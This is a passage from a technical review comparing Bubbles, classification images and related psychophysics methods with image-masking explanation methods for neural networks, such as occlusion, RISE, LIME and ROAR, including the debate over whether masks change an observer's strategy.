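Gosselin and Schyns accepted the formula but replied that an experimenter could still recover the template by using single-pixel holes and dividing the map by the ideal template. In the example, this means subtracting *u* and dividing (2, 0, 0, −1) by (1, 0, 1, 1), which gives the right weights for pixels 1, 3 and 4 but zero divided by zero for pixel 2. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, object that people often do respond to places where the ideal template is zero, such as the illusory edges of a shape or the uninformative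 surroundings of an informative region. Values close to zero are also a problem, because dividing by 0.01, for example, multiplies the random error in the map by 100. Murray and Gold seem right, because the division works only where the pictures differ substantially, and a dip or a peak in the original map is already easy to read there.

The double blur matters because the holes are often large. Blurring twice with a Gaussian hole is the same as blurring once with a hole about 1.4 times as wide. In the band between 5.62 and 11.25 cycles per face, Bonnar and colleagues used holes with a standard deviation of 1.08 degrees, so even a tiny useful spot would appear on the map as a blur with a standard deviation of about 1.5 degrees, more than a quarter of the picture's width. They report that the maps in this band looked much alike for the three tasks and showed the face as a whole, and the size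 of the holes may account for much of this. Murray and Gold suspect that the blur also explains why Bubbles seems to need fewer trials than additive noise. There is less to estimate in a blurred map, and blurred noise might need just as few trials.

### Represented, available and potent information

Gosselin and Schyns have their own names for the three quantities in the example. Represented information is what the observer's template contains, and a classification image measures it. Available information is the set of stimulus features that an ideal observer would use for the task. Potent information is what helps the observer answer correctly, and a Bubbles map measures it. They proposed that potent information is the intersection of the other two, but did not specify exactly what kind of intersection they meant.

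For a linear observer, Murray and Gold's product supplies the missing definition. It also shows that "intersection" is slightly misleading. Pixel 4 would belong to an ordinary intersection because it is both represented and available, but the observer gives it a weight of the wrong sign, so seeing it makes performance worse.

Vinette and colleagues consider potent information more useful to measure. They argue that additive noise reveals what a person has in memory, which is typically more than the person uses in the task. Whether they are right depends on what counts as use. Noise at pixel 2 changes the observer's answers, although the picture at pixel 2 never improves them. An experimenter therefore needs to know about pixel 2 to predict the observer's mistakes, but not to find out which parts of the picture help the observer.

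The proposed relation should fail for observers who are not linear. In the vernier task, the fixed line is not available information, so the relation implies that it cannot be potent information either. But if people use it to locate the other line, as Murray and Gold suggest, it would still appear in the map. They consider this outcome likely but did not run the experiment.

The same reasoning can favour Bubbles. The observer who answers X if two pixels match and Y if they differ has a blank classification image. If we hide each pixel on a random half of the trials, the observer is always right when both are visible and guesses otherwise, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%. Its accuracy is 75% on the trials where the first pixel is visible, and also on those where the second is. Both pixels therefore stand out in a Bubbles map, although the map doesn't show that the observer compares them.

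Murray and Gold concluded that additive noise is always the better choice for a linear observer, because the experimenter can calculate the result of any Bubbles experiment from the classification image. Gosselin and Schyns answered that the linear model is too narrow to set standards for research on how people categorise things. Murray and Gold replied that many nonlinear observers behave almost linearly over a small range of stimuli, and that their proof covers holes in frequency bands as well as holes in the image. Their argument is weaker for a network with many layers, where the experimenter can't calculate either map from the other. The two sides also disagree about whether seeing a face in fragments changes how people recognise it.

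### A network trained on synthetic faces

Xu, Garrod and colleagues applied Bubbles to a ten-layer convolutional network in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* (2018). To fully control how the training faces varied, they generated the faces with a three-dimensional computer model. It produced about 25 million images of 2,000 identities, each at three ages, with several expressions and under a range of head positions and lighting angles. After training on 60% of the images, the network correctly identified 99% of the rest and made no errors on faces seen from the front.

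For the Bubbles test, they split the frontal faces into five frequency bands, numbered from finest to coarsest. They ran 12,000 trials with each of ten fixed numbers of holes, from 200 to 2,000 in steps of 200, rather than adjusting the number to hold accuracy constant.

When an experiment uses several fixed numbers of holes, pooling the trials can make a useless pixel look important. Suppose the pixel is visible on 20% of trials with few holes, where the network is right 30% of the time, and on 80% of trials with many holes, where the network is right 90% of the time. If equal numbers of both kinds of trial are pooled, the network is right on 78% of trials where the pixel is visible and 42% of those where it is hidden. This difference arises because the pixel tends to be visible when more of the rest of the image is visible. Comparing trials with the same number of holes removes the problem,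 and so does holding accuracy at 75%.

Xu and colleagues measured each pixel's usefulness by mutual information, which is how much knowing whether the pixel was visible reduces uncertainty about whether the answer was right. They kept the pixels that passed a permutation test, which compares the real values with those obtained after shuffling the data. Mutual information has no sign, so it does not distinguish helpful pixels from harmful ones. In the four-pixel example, it is about 0.10 bits for pixel 1, which helps the observer, and 0.02 bits for pixel 4, which misleads it. Like the original method, this analysis uses only whether each answer was right, whereas RISE, a random-mask method from machine learning, uses the network's confidence score.

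The test found useful pixels in bands 2 to 5 and none in the finest band. In band 2 they covered details of the eyebrows and nose, in band 3 the centre of the face, and in bands 4 and 5 most of the face. Xu and colleagues say these results partly overlap with the human results in *Show Me the Features!* (2002), which used the same three tasks as Bonnar and colleagues.

They see a larger difference in which frequencies people and the network use. People identify faces mainly from a middle band, around 8 to 16 cycles per face, while the network used all the bands and relied more on the coarser ones. This conclusion comes mostly from a separate test that removed whole bands from the pictures. The network still identified 97% of the faces without the finest band, but only 16% without the two finest, even though all the coarser bands remained. It did very badly with any single band alone. The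 network wasn't trained on filtered faces, so some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked information it needed.

Xu and colleagues also compared their result with a class activation map. This method weights each activation map from the last convolutional layer by how much it contributes to the chosen identity, then adds them up. It highlighted similar regions of the face. The agreement is reassuring, but it is a weak test because the class activation map had only 7 by 7 cells and could not have separated the eyebrows from the eyes. Unlike Bubbles, it also cannot show which frequency band a feature belongs to.

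An ideal observer would have been the most useful addition. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the network used eyebrows because of how it processes faces or because the computer-generated identities happened to differ a lot in their eyebrows. The comparison with people has the same weakness, since the human participants had judged photographs of other faces.

### Rats, people and networks on the same objects

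Later studies showed several kinds of observer the same pictures. *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* (2017) compared people with an ideal observer and with AlexNet, an early deep network for recognising photographs. People relied on a few features of each object, but these features mostly differed between people, so a human map averaged across participants may not fit any individual well.

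Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, used data from rats that had learned to distinguish two objects shown at different angles, sizes and positions. They used VGG-16, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. To find out what each layer could contribute, they trained a linear classifier to name the object from that layer's activations, and ran Bubbles on the classifier's answers. They gave each classifier 3,000 masked pictures of each of 16 views. They also blurred the pictures, added noise and shifted them to imitate a rat's poor eyesight and head movements.

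One object was a tripod with three lobes. Seeing the tips of the lobes helped the rats recognize it, but seeing where the lobes met made them more likely to be wrong. In the network's later layers, the useful regions lay mostly along the edges of the lobes. The maps for individual rats had a correlation of about 0.4 with the ideal observer's. The network's maps were not much more similar to the rats' or the ideal observer's than maps from a classifier that worked on raw pixels were.

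Muratore and colleagues then checked whether each observer kept using the same part of the tripod when the tripod changed position or size. They aligned the useful regions from different views and measured how much they overlapped. The overlap was about 30% for individual rats and 60% for the ideal observer, but never more than 20% for the network. They conclude that rats rely on features of the object itself more consistently than the network does.

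This comparison is less direct than it seems. In early tests with masked pictures, the classifiers gave the same answer whichever object was behind the mask. Muratore and colleagues therefore included masked pictures in the classifiers' training, as they had in the rats', so the maps describe classifiers that had learned to handle masks. The result also changed in an experiment without masks, in which rats and classifiers sorted complete tripods whose shapes varied at random. To make the maps, the researchers subtracted the average of the rejected shapes from the average of the accepted ones. From the middle layers onwards, the network's maps had a correlation of about 0.7 with the rats', compared with almost 0.9 between one rat and another. The task was different too, so the masks may not fully explain the change, but the low agreement in the Bubbles experiment cannot be taken as a general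 measure of how differently rats and the network recognise objects.

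## Hiding image regions to explain a network

Machine-learning researchers developed their own ways of hiding parts of an image, usually to explain why a network gave one photograph a certain label. These methods produce an importance map (also called a saliency map), which scores each region of the photograph by how much it affects the network's output.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 methods that explain a model by removing some of its input. They found that three choices define each method: how to remove a region, which output to measure, and how to summarise the results as one value per region. A network needs a value for every pixel, so the researcher has to fill the removed region with something, such as grey or blur, and the choice of fill can change the resulting map. The three choices can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues built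 more than 60 new methods this way. The main methods for photographs all measure the score for one class and differ mostly in how they summarise the results.

### One region at a time

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network that names an object has located it in the picture or is relying on the surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they covered part of a photograph with a grey square and recorded the network's score for the correct class. They moved the square and repeated the measurement until it had crossed the whole picture. The value of a region is the loss from hiding it:

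value = score for the whole image − score with the region hidden

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the score for "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still in view, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded from examples like this that the network locates objects. In a photograph of a car, the activation map with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer responded mainly to the lettering, but the score for the correct class depended most on a wheel. The strongest response inside a network therefore doesn't reliably show what its answer depends on.

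Zhou and colleagues later filled the square with random pixel values instead of grey, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

### Many regions at random

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. To make each mask, they fill a 7-by-7 grid with random ones and zeros, each equally likely. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending the values smoothly between cells, and cut out a 224-by-224 piece at a random position to fit the image. They multiply the image by the mask, run the result through the network and record the score for the class of interest. They used 4,000 masks per image for the network VGG-16 and 8,000 for the network ResNet-50. A location's importance is the average score over all the masks, weighted by how much of that location each mask showed.

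A coarse grid avoids the fine speckle that masking each pixel independently would produce, since such small changes can greatly alter a network's score. It also reduces the number of possible masks, although a 7 by 7 grid still allows about 560 trillion, of which 8,000 is a tiny sample.

A map can also explain the score for an incorrect class. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of several sheep a score for "cow" as well as for "sheep", and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may have contained few black sheep.

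Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already used random hiding in a method called LIME, which fits a simple formula to a network's behaviour around one image. A program divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It greys out a random selection of them, records the score, and repeats this many times. It then finds the weights that best predict the score from a sum:

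score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₘzₘ

Here *z* is 1 for a visible superpixel and 0 for a grey one, and *b* is the superpixel's weight. Versions of the image with few grey patches count more than versions with many, because the formula only has to hold near the original image. The program keeps a few superpixels, ten in the photograph example, and sets the other weights to zero.

In that example, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, with scores of 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.32 for "electric guitar". The superpixels with the largest weights for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

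Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to label any picture with snow "wolf". Before seeing LIME's maps, 10 of 27 people trusted this classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was an easy case, because snow fills a definite part of the picture and is obviously a bad reason to answer "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME could not explain a network that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint is everywhere and no pattern of visible and grey patches can account for the label.

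### Searching for the smallest region

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for a single mask instead of averaging over many. In what they call the deletion game, a program searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. It tries to minimise

λ × (amount of image removed) + (score after removal)

where λ sets the penalty for removing more of the image. The program uses gradient descent. At each step, it calculates how a slight change to each mask value would affect the total, then moves all the values slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps and removed regions by blurring them. They also describe a preservation game, in which the program searches for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is gone. Both games require access to the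 network's internal workings, whereas a sliding patch, RISE and LIME need only its outputs.

A search this flexible can find masks that change the network's output without hiding anything important. One search produced swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp patterns in the sky instead of covering the pole. To make such results less likely, Fong and Vedaldi built each mask from a 28-by-28 grid, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and randomly shifted the mask by a few pixels relative to the image at each step.

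Anyone can check the result of this approach by editing the picture. In one example, the network gave a photograph of a truck a score of 0.717, and another explanation method highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box over the bumper raised the score to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the optimised mask lowered it substantially.

### RISE and Bubbles share a formula

For an image shown through *n* masks, the RISE map is

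RISE = (f₁M₁ + f₂M₂ + … + fₙMₙ) ÷ (n × average mask value)

where M₁ is the first mask, f₁ is the score for the image behind it, and the average mask value is one half. The Bubbles formula given earlier has the same form:

Bubbles = (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + cₙMₙ) ÷ (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ)

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so only the masks from correct trials count in the numerator. In the long run, the masks in the denominator add up to *n* times their average value. Replacing each confidence score with 1 or 0 therefore turns RISE into Bubbles.

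The two methods still differ slightly because RISE divides by how often a location is expected to be visible, while Bubbles divides by how often it was actually visible. With 8,000 masks, a location expected to be visible 4,000 times will typically be visible about 45 times more or fewer, and RISE leaves this error of about 1% in the map.

Petsiuk and colleagues cite neither Bubbles nor classification images. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) adapts RISE to networks that judge whether two photographs show the same person. It replaces the enlarged grids with soft Gaussian spots at random positions, like the holes in Bubbles, but does not cite Bubbles either. Each mask's weight is the similarity that the network computes between the masked face and the other, unmasked one. The map highlighted the eyes when one of the faces wore a surgical mask, and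 the mouth and nose when it wore sunglasses.

LIME is also closely related to these methods. Suppose each region is visible on a random half of the trials, all trials count equally, and LIME keeps every weight. In the long run, a region's weight is then the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. This is twice the amount by which the region's RISE value exceeds the overall average score. Vinette and colleagues used the same kind of regression on their Bubbles data.

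A Bubbles map usually combines many pictures, such as faces with the eyes always in the same place, while a RISE map describes one picture. This changes what the map contains even if the network is linear. Fong and Vedaldi point out that, for a linear network, masking one image tests each weight multiplied by the image's value at that pixel. A Bubbles map instead shows each weight multiplied by the ideal template's value there.

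Suppose a network treats a road as evidence for "car", and every picture of a car or a truck includes the same road. RISE will highlight the road in a picture of a car, because hiding it lowers the score for "car". In a Bubbles experiment with both vehicles, revealing the road makes the network answer "car" more often for both. This raises accuracy on cars and lowers it on trucks, so the road does not stand out on the Bubbles map if the network is otherwise unbiased.

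RISE also uses the confidence score, which usually gives more information per trial than a right or wrong answer does.

Bubbles experiments normally vary how much of the image is visible, adjusting the number of holes to keep accuracy near 75%, whereas RISE shows about half of every image, however easy or hard it is to recognise. If the network's confidence stays close to 100% whichever half is visible, or if it never recognises the object, the RISE map will be mostly noise.

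Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, note that Petsiuk and colleagues did not explain their choice of settings. Brunke and colleagues made three RISE maps for each of 1,000 photographs. They used 32,768 masks per map, four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues, but the three maps agreed closely for only 389 photographs. The exact number means little because they chose the threshold for agreement themselves. For one photograph of a goldfish, the maps disagreed when the masks showed half of the image and agreed when they showed a tenth.

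Researchers who use RISE usually don't run a significance test either. They tend to scale the colours from the lowest value on the map to the highest, so some region looks bright even if every value is noise. A permutation test like the one Xu and colleagues applied to Bubbles would also work if the experimenter shuffled the scores among the masks.

### When either of two features is enough

Suppose a photograph shows a car from the side, and a network gives "car" a score of 1 if at least one wheel is visible and 0 if neither is. Covering either wheel alone leaves the score at 1 because the other is still visible. Covering one wheel at a time therefore gives both wheels a value of zero, although the network uses nothing else in the picture.

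Now suppose each wheel is visible in a random half of the masks. When the front wheel is visible, the score is always 1. When it is hidden, the score is 1 if the rear wheel is visible and 0 if it isn't, so the average is 0.5. The same is true of the rear wheel. The overall average is 0.75, so the RISE map has a value of 1 at the wheels and 0.75 everywhere else.

Both results are correct, because the two methods measure different things. The sliding patch tests whether the network needs a region when the rest of the picture is intact. This is the right test for whether mud on one wheel would make the network fail. Random masks test how much a region helps on average when other regions may be missing, so they are better for finding everything the network can use.

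The table compares this network with one that gives a score of 1 only if both wheels are visible.

| | One wheel is enough | Both wheels are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from hiding only the front wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Average score with the front wheel visible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average score with the front wheel hidden | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest region whose removal ruins the score | Both wheels | Either wheel |
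| Smallest region that preserves the score | Either wheel | Both wheels |

Showing the front wheel raises the average score by 0.5 whether the network needs one wheel or both, so the two RISE maps have the same pattern and differ only in overall level. Scaling the colours makes them look identical. A sliding patch or an optimised mask would distinguish the networks, and so would RISE with sparser masks. If each wheel is visible in a tenth of the masks, showing the front wheel raises the average score by 0.9 when one wheel is enough, but by only 0.1 when both are needed.

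Sparse masks become more useful as the number of interchangeable features grows. If any one of five features is enough for a correct classification, revealing a given one raises the probability of that classification by about 0.06 when each is visible half of the time, and by about 0.66 when each is visible a tenth of the time. A similar effect may explain why the goldfish maps agreed only when the masks were sparse.

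LIME's result depends on how heavily it weights nearly complete images. If all masks count equally, each wheel gets a coefficient of 0.5. If only images with at most one wheel hidden count, every score is 1 and both coefficients are zero, as with the sliding patch.

Covert and colleagues found that the most popular summary is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average gain in score from adding a region, over every order in which the regions could be added. If one wheel is enough, adding the first wheel raises the score from 0 to 1, and if both are necessary, adding the second does. Each wheel's Shapley value is therefore 0.5 in both cases, so this summary is also the same for the two networks.

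The problem with removing one thing at a time also appears in real data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and limited each classifier to ten words per review so that they knew which words mattered. When the classifier was a decision tree, LIME found more than 90% of the important words, while a method that removed words one by one found far fewer, because changing a single word often had no effect on the answer.

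### Detectors, transformers and vision-language models

Researchers now also apply these methods to networks that do more than label whole photographs, such as object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find. In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) review ways of explaining detectors, including D-RISE, a version of RISE. They searched Google Scholar for articles containing both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection" and found 1,070 from 2022 and 3,680 from 2024, although these counts include articles that only mention the terms.

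RISE also works on transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and combines information from them using learned attention weights. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested it on two transformers and two convolutional networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. They compared RISE, using 4,000 masks from an 8-by-8 grid, to maps calculated from each network's internal activations or attention weights. To evaluate a map, they set pixels to zero in order of importance and averaged the network's score as the image disappeared, so a lower average is better. RISE averaged 0.09 to 0.13 on the four networks, and the internal maps averaged 0.22 to 0.54. The test may have favored RISE, which also hides pixels by setting them to zero.

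The result was different for photographs of manufactured products, which the networks had to sort into good and defective. RISE did worse than the internal maps on three of the four networks. On one convolutional network, it scored 0.89 and the internal map scored 0.41. Finer mask grids did not consistently improve the results. RISE may have done worse because holes in a picture of a product look like damage, which would keep the score for "defective" high wherever the holes were. Jia and colleagues recommend RISE mainly as a reference for checking faster methods, because it runs the network 4,000 times for each image.

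For models that produce text, researchers can measure how masking an image changes the probability of a word. Petsiuk and colleagues masked parts of a photograph that a network had captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street". They recorded the probability of "horse", and then of "carriage", given the words before it, which produced a separate map for each word. They could also make a map for "white", which was not in the caption.

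The same procedure works for current vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, as long as the experimenter can read the model's word probabilities. If only the text is available, the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong, as in Bubbles. Many of these models also generate their words partly at random. This randomness acts like the internal noise of a human observer, so the experimenter might need more masks to get a stable map.

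## Choosing masks that do not change the observer

Bubbles, RISE and LIME use an observer's responses to partly hidden images to explain how that observer processes whole ones. The explanation holds only if the observer processes both in the same way. People who see only a few fragments may use features they would normally ignore, and a network may respond to the mask as well as to the picture behind it. Vision scientists were already debating this problem in 2004, twelve years before LIME.

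### Fat and thin squares

The clearest human evidence comes from a task studied with both noise and holes. In *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*, Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000) showed people variants of the Kanizsa square, an illusion made from four discs, each with a wedge missing. When the wedges face inwards, people see a square whose sides continue across the blank space between the discs. Turning each disc by 1.75 degrees made the sides seem to bulge outwards or bend inwards, and observers said whether the square was "fat" or "thin".

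The experiment had five conditions. In one, thin curved lines joined the discs, giving the square real sides. In another, the sides were illusory. Two more made the square appear to lie behind a surface with four holes. In the fragmented condition, all the wedges faced the same way, so nobody saw a square, but the rotation of each disc still indicated the correct answer. Three observers each completed 10,000 trials per condition in white noise, and the computer adjusted the pattern's contrast to keep their accuracy at 75%.

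Except in the condition with real lines, the space between the discs is equally blank in fat and thin patterns, and an ideal observer ignored it. In the four conditions where human observers saw a square, however, noise along its vertical sides changed their answers, even in the gaps between the discs, and each person's maps were nearly identical across these conditions. In the fragmented condition, all three people relied almost entirely on the top-left disc. These maps are unlikely to be due to chance, since about ten of the 10,000 pixels in each map should pass the significance test by luck, and on average 327 passed.

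### The same task through holes

Murray and Gold repeated the illusory and fragmented conditions as a Bubbles experiment, with three students who did not know its purpose. The holes had a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, in a pattern about 3 degrees wide. Holes were added after wrong answers and removed after pairs of right answers, which kept accuracy near 71%. This took about 30 holes, which together revealed at most about a fifth of the pattern.

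In the fragmented condition, every student's map peaked at two or three discs. With additive noise, all three of Gold's observers and five more people whom Murray tested later had used one disc. The students probably used whichever disc was visible on each trial, so their maps included discs they would have ignored in the whole pattern. In the illusory condition, one student used a single disc, whereas people in the noise experiments had used one or two whole sides of the square. Scattered fragments don't produce a strong illusion, so this student may not have seen a square to judge.

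The Bubbles maps were also blank between the discs, but only because masks cannot reveal that people use a blank region. Murray and Gold therefore had to separate this limit of the method from any change the holes had caused in the observers' strategy. They applied the formula for the bubbles image to the noise maps to predict the maps that Gold's observers would have produced if the holes had not affected their strategy. The predicted map for the fragmented condition showed only the top-left disc, unlike any of the measured maps.

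The two experiments differed in other ways too. Murray and Gold used white discs instead of black ones and turned them by 10 degrees, but noise experiments with white discs and turns of up to 8 degrees had given the original result. Murray and Gold don't discuss the display time, which was 200 milliseconds instead of 500. A shorter display might weaken the illusion, but it is unlikely to make people use more discs.

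Showing only some frequency bands can change which information an observer uses. Murray and Gold cite two experiments on letters. People who saw intact letters used only a narrow band of the available frequencies, but people who saw one band at a time could identify the letter from whichever band appeared. Bubbles maps with a separate layer for each band, like those Bonnar and colleagues made for faces, may therefore include bands that people don't use when the whole face is visible.

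### The control experiment with faces

Gosselin and Schyns anticipated the problem in their original 2001 paper. After mapping the useful parts of faces, they tested how well people could identify the original faces, "diagnostic" faces that showed only the useful parts, and "nondiagnostic" faces that showed only the rest. Over a range of display times, people did about as well with the diagnostic faces as with the originals, and much worse with the nondiagnostic ones. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that the maps showed what people use in whole faces.

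Murray and Gold object that all the pictures had the same contrast energy, which is the sum of the squared differences between each pixel and the background. If the useful parts hold a quarter of a face's contrast energy, the experimenter has to quadruple the energy in those parts to bring the diagnostic picture up to the original's total. This doubles their contrast. People did slightly but consistently better with the diagnostic faces than with the originals, and Gosselin and Schyns thought the extra contrast was probably the reason. If the useful parts had the same contrast in both pictures, people might have done worse on the diagnostic faces, which would suggest that other parts of the face help too.

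Matching the contrast would still leave a larger problem, because equal accuracy does not imply the same strategy. For example, a face might have five features, each enough to identify it, and a person might normally look only at one eye. In a Bubbles experiment, this person uses whichever feature is visible, so all five appear on the map. The diagnostic picture made from that map includes the eye, so the person identifies the picture as easily as the original. The control experiment then seems to confirm the map, although four of its five features play no part in how this person recognises a whole face.

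Murray and Gold mention other possibilities. People might use a larger area when they see the whole face but combine the information less efficiently. The additional parts might also help in some ways but interfere with neighbouring parts in others, leaving accuracy about the same.

Researchers run much the same control on a network when they show it only the highlighted regions and check whether its score stays high, as in Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game. A high score means that those regions are sufficient to produce it, but not that the network depended on them when it saw the whole picture.

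### The reply and the answer to it

Gosselin and Schyns defended their method in *No troubles with bubbles* (2004). According to Murray and Gold, it reported a new face experiment in which holes and additive noise revealed roughly similar strategies. Murray and Gold answer that Gosselin and Schyns calculated the noise maps incorrectly. When there are many faces but only two possible responses, a linear observer would normally have one template for each face, so summing all the noise that led to each response mixes the templates. They also point out that finding the same strategy in one task can't show that holes are harmless in general, since the fat-or-thin task is a counterexample.

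According to Murray and Gold, the reply did not discuss what that task showed about strategy. It did argue that holes disrupt people only if they are too large, and that people are used to seeing objects partly covered by others. Murray and Gold doubt the comparison with everyday life, where one object usually hides a large, continuous piece of another and people rarely have to recognise a face through 25 small gaps.

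Gosselin and Schyns also measured how much contrast energy the underlying face needed for people to recognise it. The amount fell linearly as the number of holes increased, which they took to indicate a constant strategy. Murray and Gold consider this interpretation plausible but unproven. Their more practical objection is that the experiment used 400 to 700 very small holes, whereas earlier Bubbles experiments used around 25 medium-sized ones. With hundreds of tiny holes, part of every sizeable feature is visible on every trial, so people have little reason to switch between features.

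Murray and Gold doubt that additive noise changed people's strategy instead, partly because human vision is noisy anyway. Also, in nearly every task tested, including the fat-or-thin task, the contrast energy that people need rises linearly with the power of the added noise. A linear observer would show the same pattern if its template stayed equally efficient at every noise level. This argument doesn't apply to networks, which usually have no internal noise and may never have been trained on noisy images. For example, Borji and Lin's ImageNet networks gave almost meaningless outputs for noise.

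Murray and Gold need only one clear case to show that holes can change a strategy, and the fat-or-thin task provides it. But three students and one illusion are thin evidence for their further claim that holes seem certain to do so "in many tasks". Later evidence on faces is more favourable to Bubbles. In *When less is more*, Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015) measured how well people process whole faces and how many holes they need. People who were better with whole faces needed fewer holes. The correlation was −0.79, and it was still −0.72 after the researchers controlled for general visual and cognitive ability. Royer and colleagues conclude that hiding much of a face has little effect on how people process it. The result is good evidence that both tasks draw on the same skill, but weaker evidence about which features people use, because someone who knows faces well could use one feature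 in a whole face and several others in fragments and still do well at both.

### A milder kind of noise

Murray and Gold suggest still multiplying the picture by a random mask, but one without holes. They would multiply each pixel's contrast by a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a small standard deviation, such as 0.1. The whole picture then remains visible, with slightly more contrast in some places and slightly less in others. For a linear observer, the map would contain the same information as an ordinary bubbles image. In 2004 they were still testing whether the milder noise left people's strategies unchanged.

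An observer that uses only the stronger of two features illustrates the difference. If feature A provides 1.0 units of evidence for the correct answer and feature B provides 0.6, the observer's total is 1.0.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the whole image | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average gain from showing the feature, with the other shown half the time | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Loss from hiding only this feature | 0.4 | 0 |
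| Gain from making this feature 10% stronger | 0.1 | 0 |

The observer does not use B when the whole image is visible. Mild noise gives B no importance, but random hiding gives it almost half as much as A. The observer will sometimes rely on B, for instance when something covers A, so the random-hiding result still helps predict how the observer performs on obstructed images.

Mild noise requires more trials when the observer is a person. The milder multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a pixel that is fully visible half the time and hidden the other half, so each pixel moves a linear observer's total only a fifth as much. If most of the variance in the total comes from internal noise, an equally clear map takes about 25 times as many trials.

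A network without internal noise largely avoids this problem, provided the experimenter records its score and not just whether its answer was right. But if the network's confidence is already close to 100%, small changes barely affect it, so it is better to record the logit, which is the value for the class before the network converts it into a probability. Varying the contrast smoothly over larger patches would probably also be safer than using independent noise at each pixel, for the same reason that RISE uses a coarse grid.

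### How a mask changes a network's answer

A trained network has fixed weights, but it can still apply a different rule to a masked image. Adding one ReLU is enough to build the observer in the table:

total = B + ReLU(A − B)

In the whole image, A − B is 0.4. ReLU leaves this difference unchanged, B cancels out, and the total equals A. If a mask hides A, the difference is negative, ReLU replaces it with zero, and the total equals B. The mask has changed the network's template from one with all its weight on A to one with all its weight on B. Large networks contain many thousands of ReLUs, and a mask can switch any number of them.

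Masks can also add features to the image. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one on its left outputs zero everywhere on a row of four pixels with a brightness of 0.8. If a grey patch with a brightness of 0.5 covers the right half, the filter outputs 0.3 at the border, as it would at the edge of a real object. With a gradual border, such as 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, the largest output is 0.1. Soft-edged holes therefore reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the network can still respond to the shape of the hole.

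A mask's shape can affect the network's answer. Petsiuk and colleagues warn in the RISE paper that a network may label an oval piece of a photograph a balloon if it appears on a plain background. So they started with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, instead of a plain background, when they tested maps by gradually adding important pixels.

Missingness bias is the bias caused by a network's response to the fill. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of photographs and found that a convolutional network's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle". *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking medical scans made a network more likely to classify them as healthy, even when the tumour was still visible. The shift persisted when the mask spared the central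 patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

To measure the bias, an experimenter removes random regions from many images and compares how often the network gives each answer before and after. Random removal should not systematically favour one class. If a network labels 50% of scans "healthy" when they are whole and 80% when they are masked, something about the masking is shifting its answers towards "healthy".

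If masking biases the score equally everywhere, the map can still show which regions matter. Suppose hiding any patch of a scan lowers the "tumour" score by 0.1, and hiding the tumour lowers it by a further 0.5. The whole map rises by 0.1, but the tumour still stands out. The map can mislead when the fill's effect varies across the image. A grey square over grey tissue may change little, while the same square over the dark border of the scan creates a bright object with four sharp edges. The border may then look important even though the network does not use it in whole scans.

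### Retraining on masked images

If masks cause problems because they are unfamiliar to the network, one solution is to train a network on masked images. Hooker and colleagues did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In both the training and test photographs, they replaced the pixels that an importance map ranked highest with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch. If the pixels were important, the new network should be less accurate than one trained after removing the same number of pixels at random.

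Much of the damage in these results comes from unfamiliarity. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs got about 77% of whole test photographs right, but only about 0.5% after Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random. A network trained on photographs with 90% of their pixels missing got about 63% right. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the first network couldn't use it in that form. Many popular importance maps also did no better in the test than random rankings.

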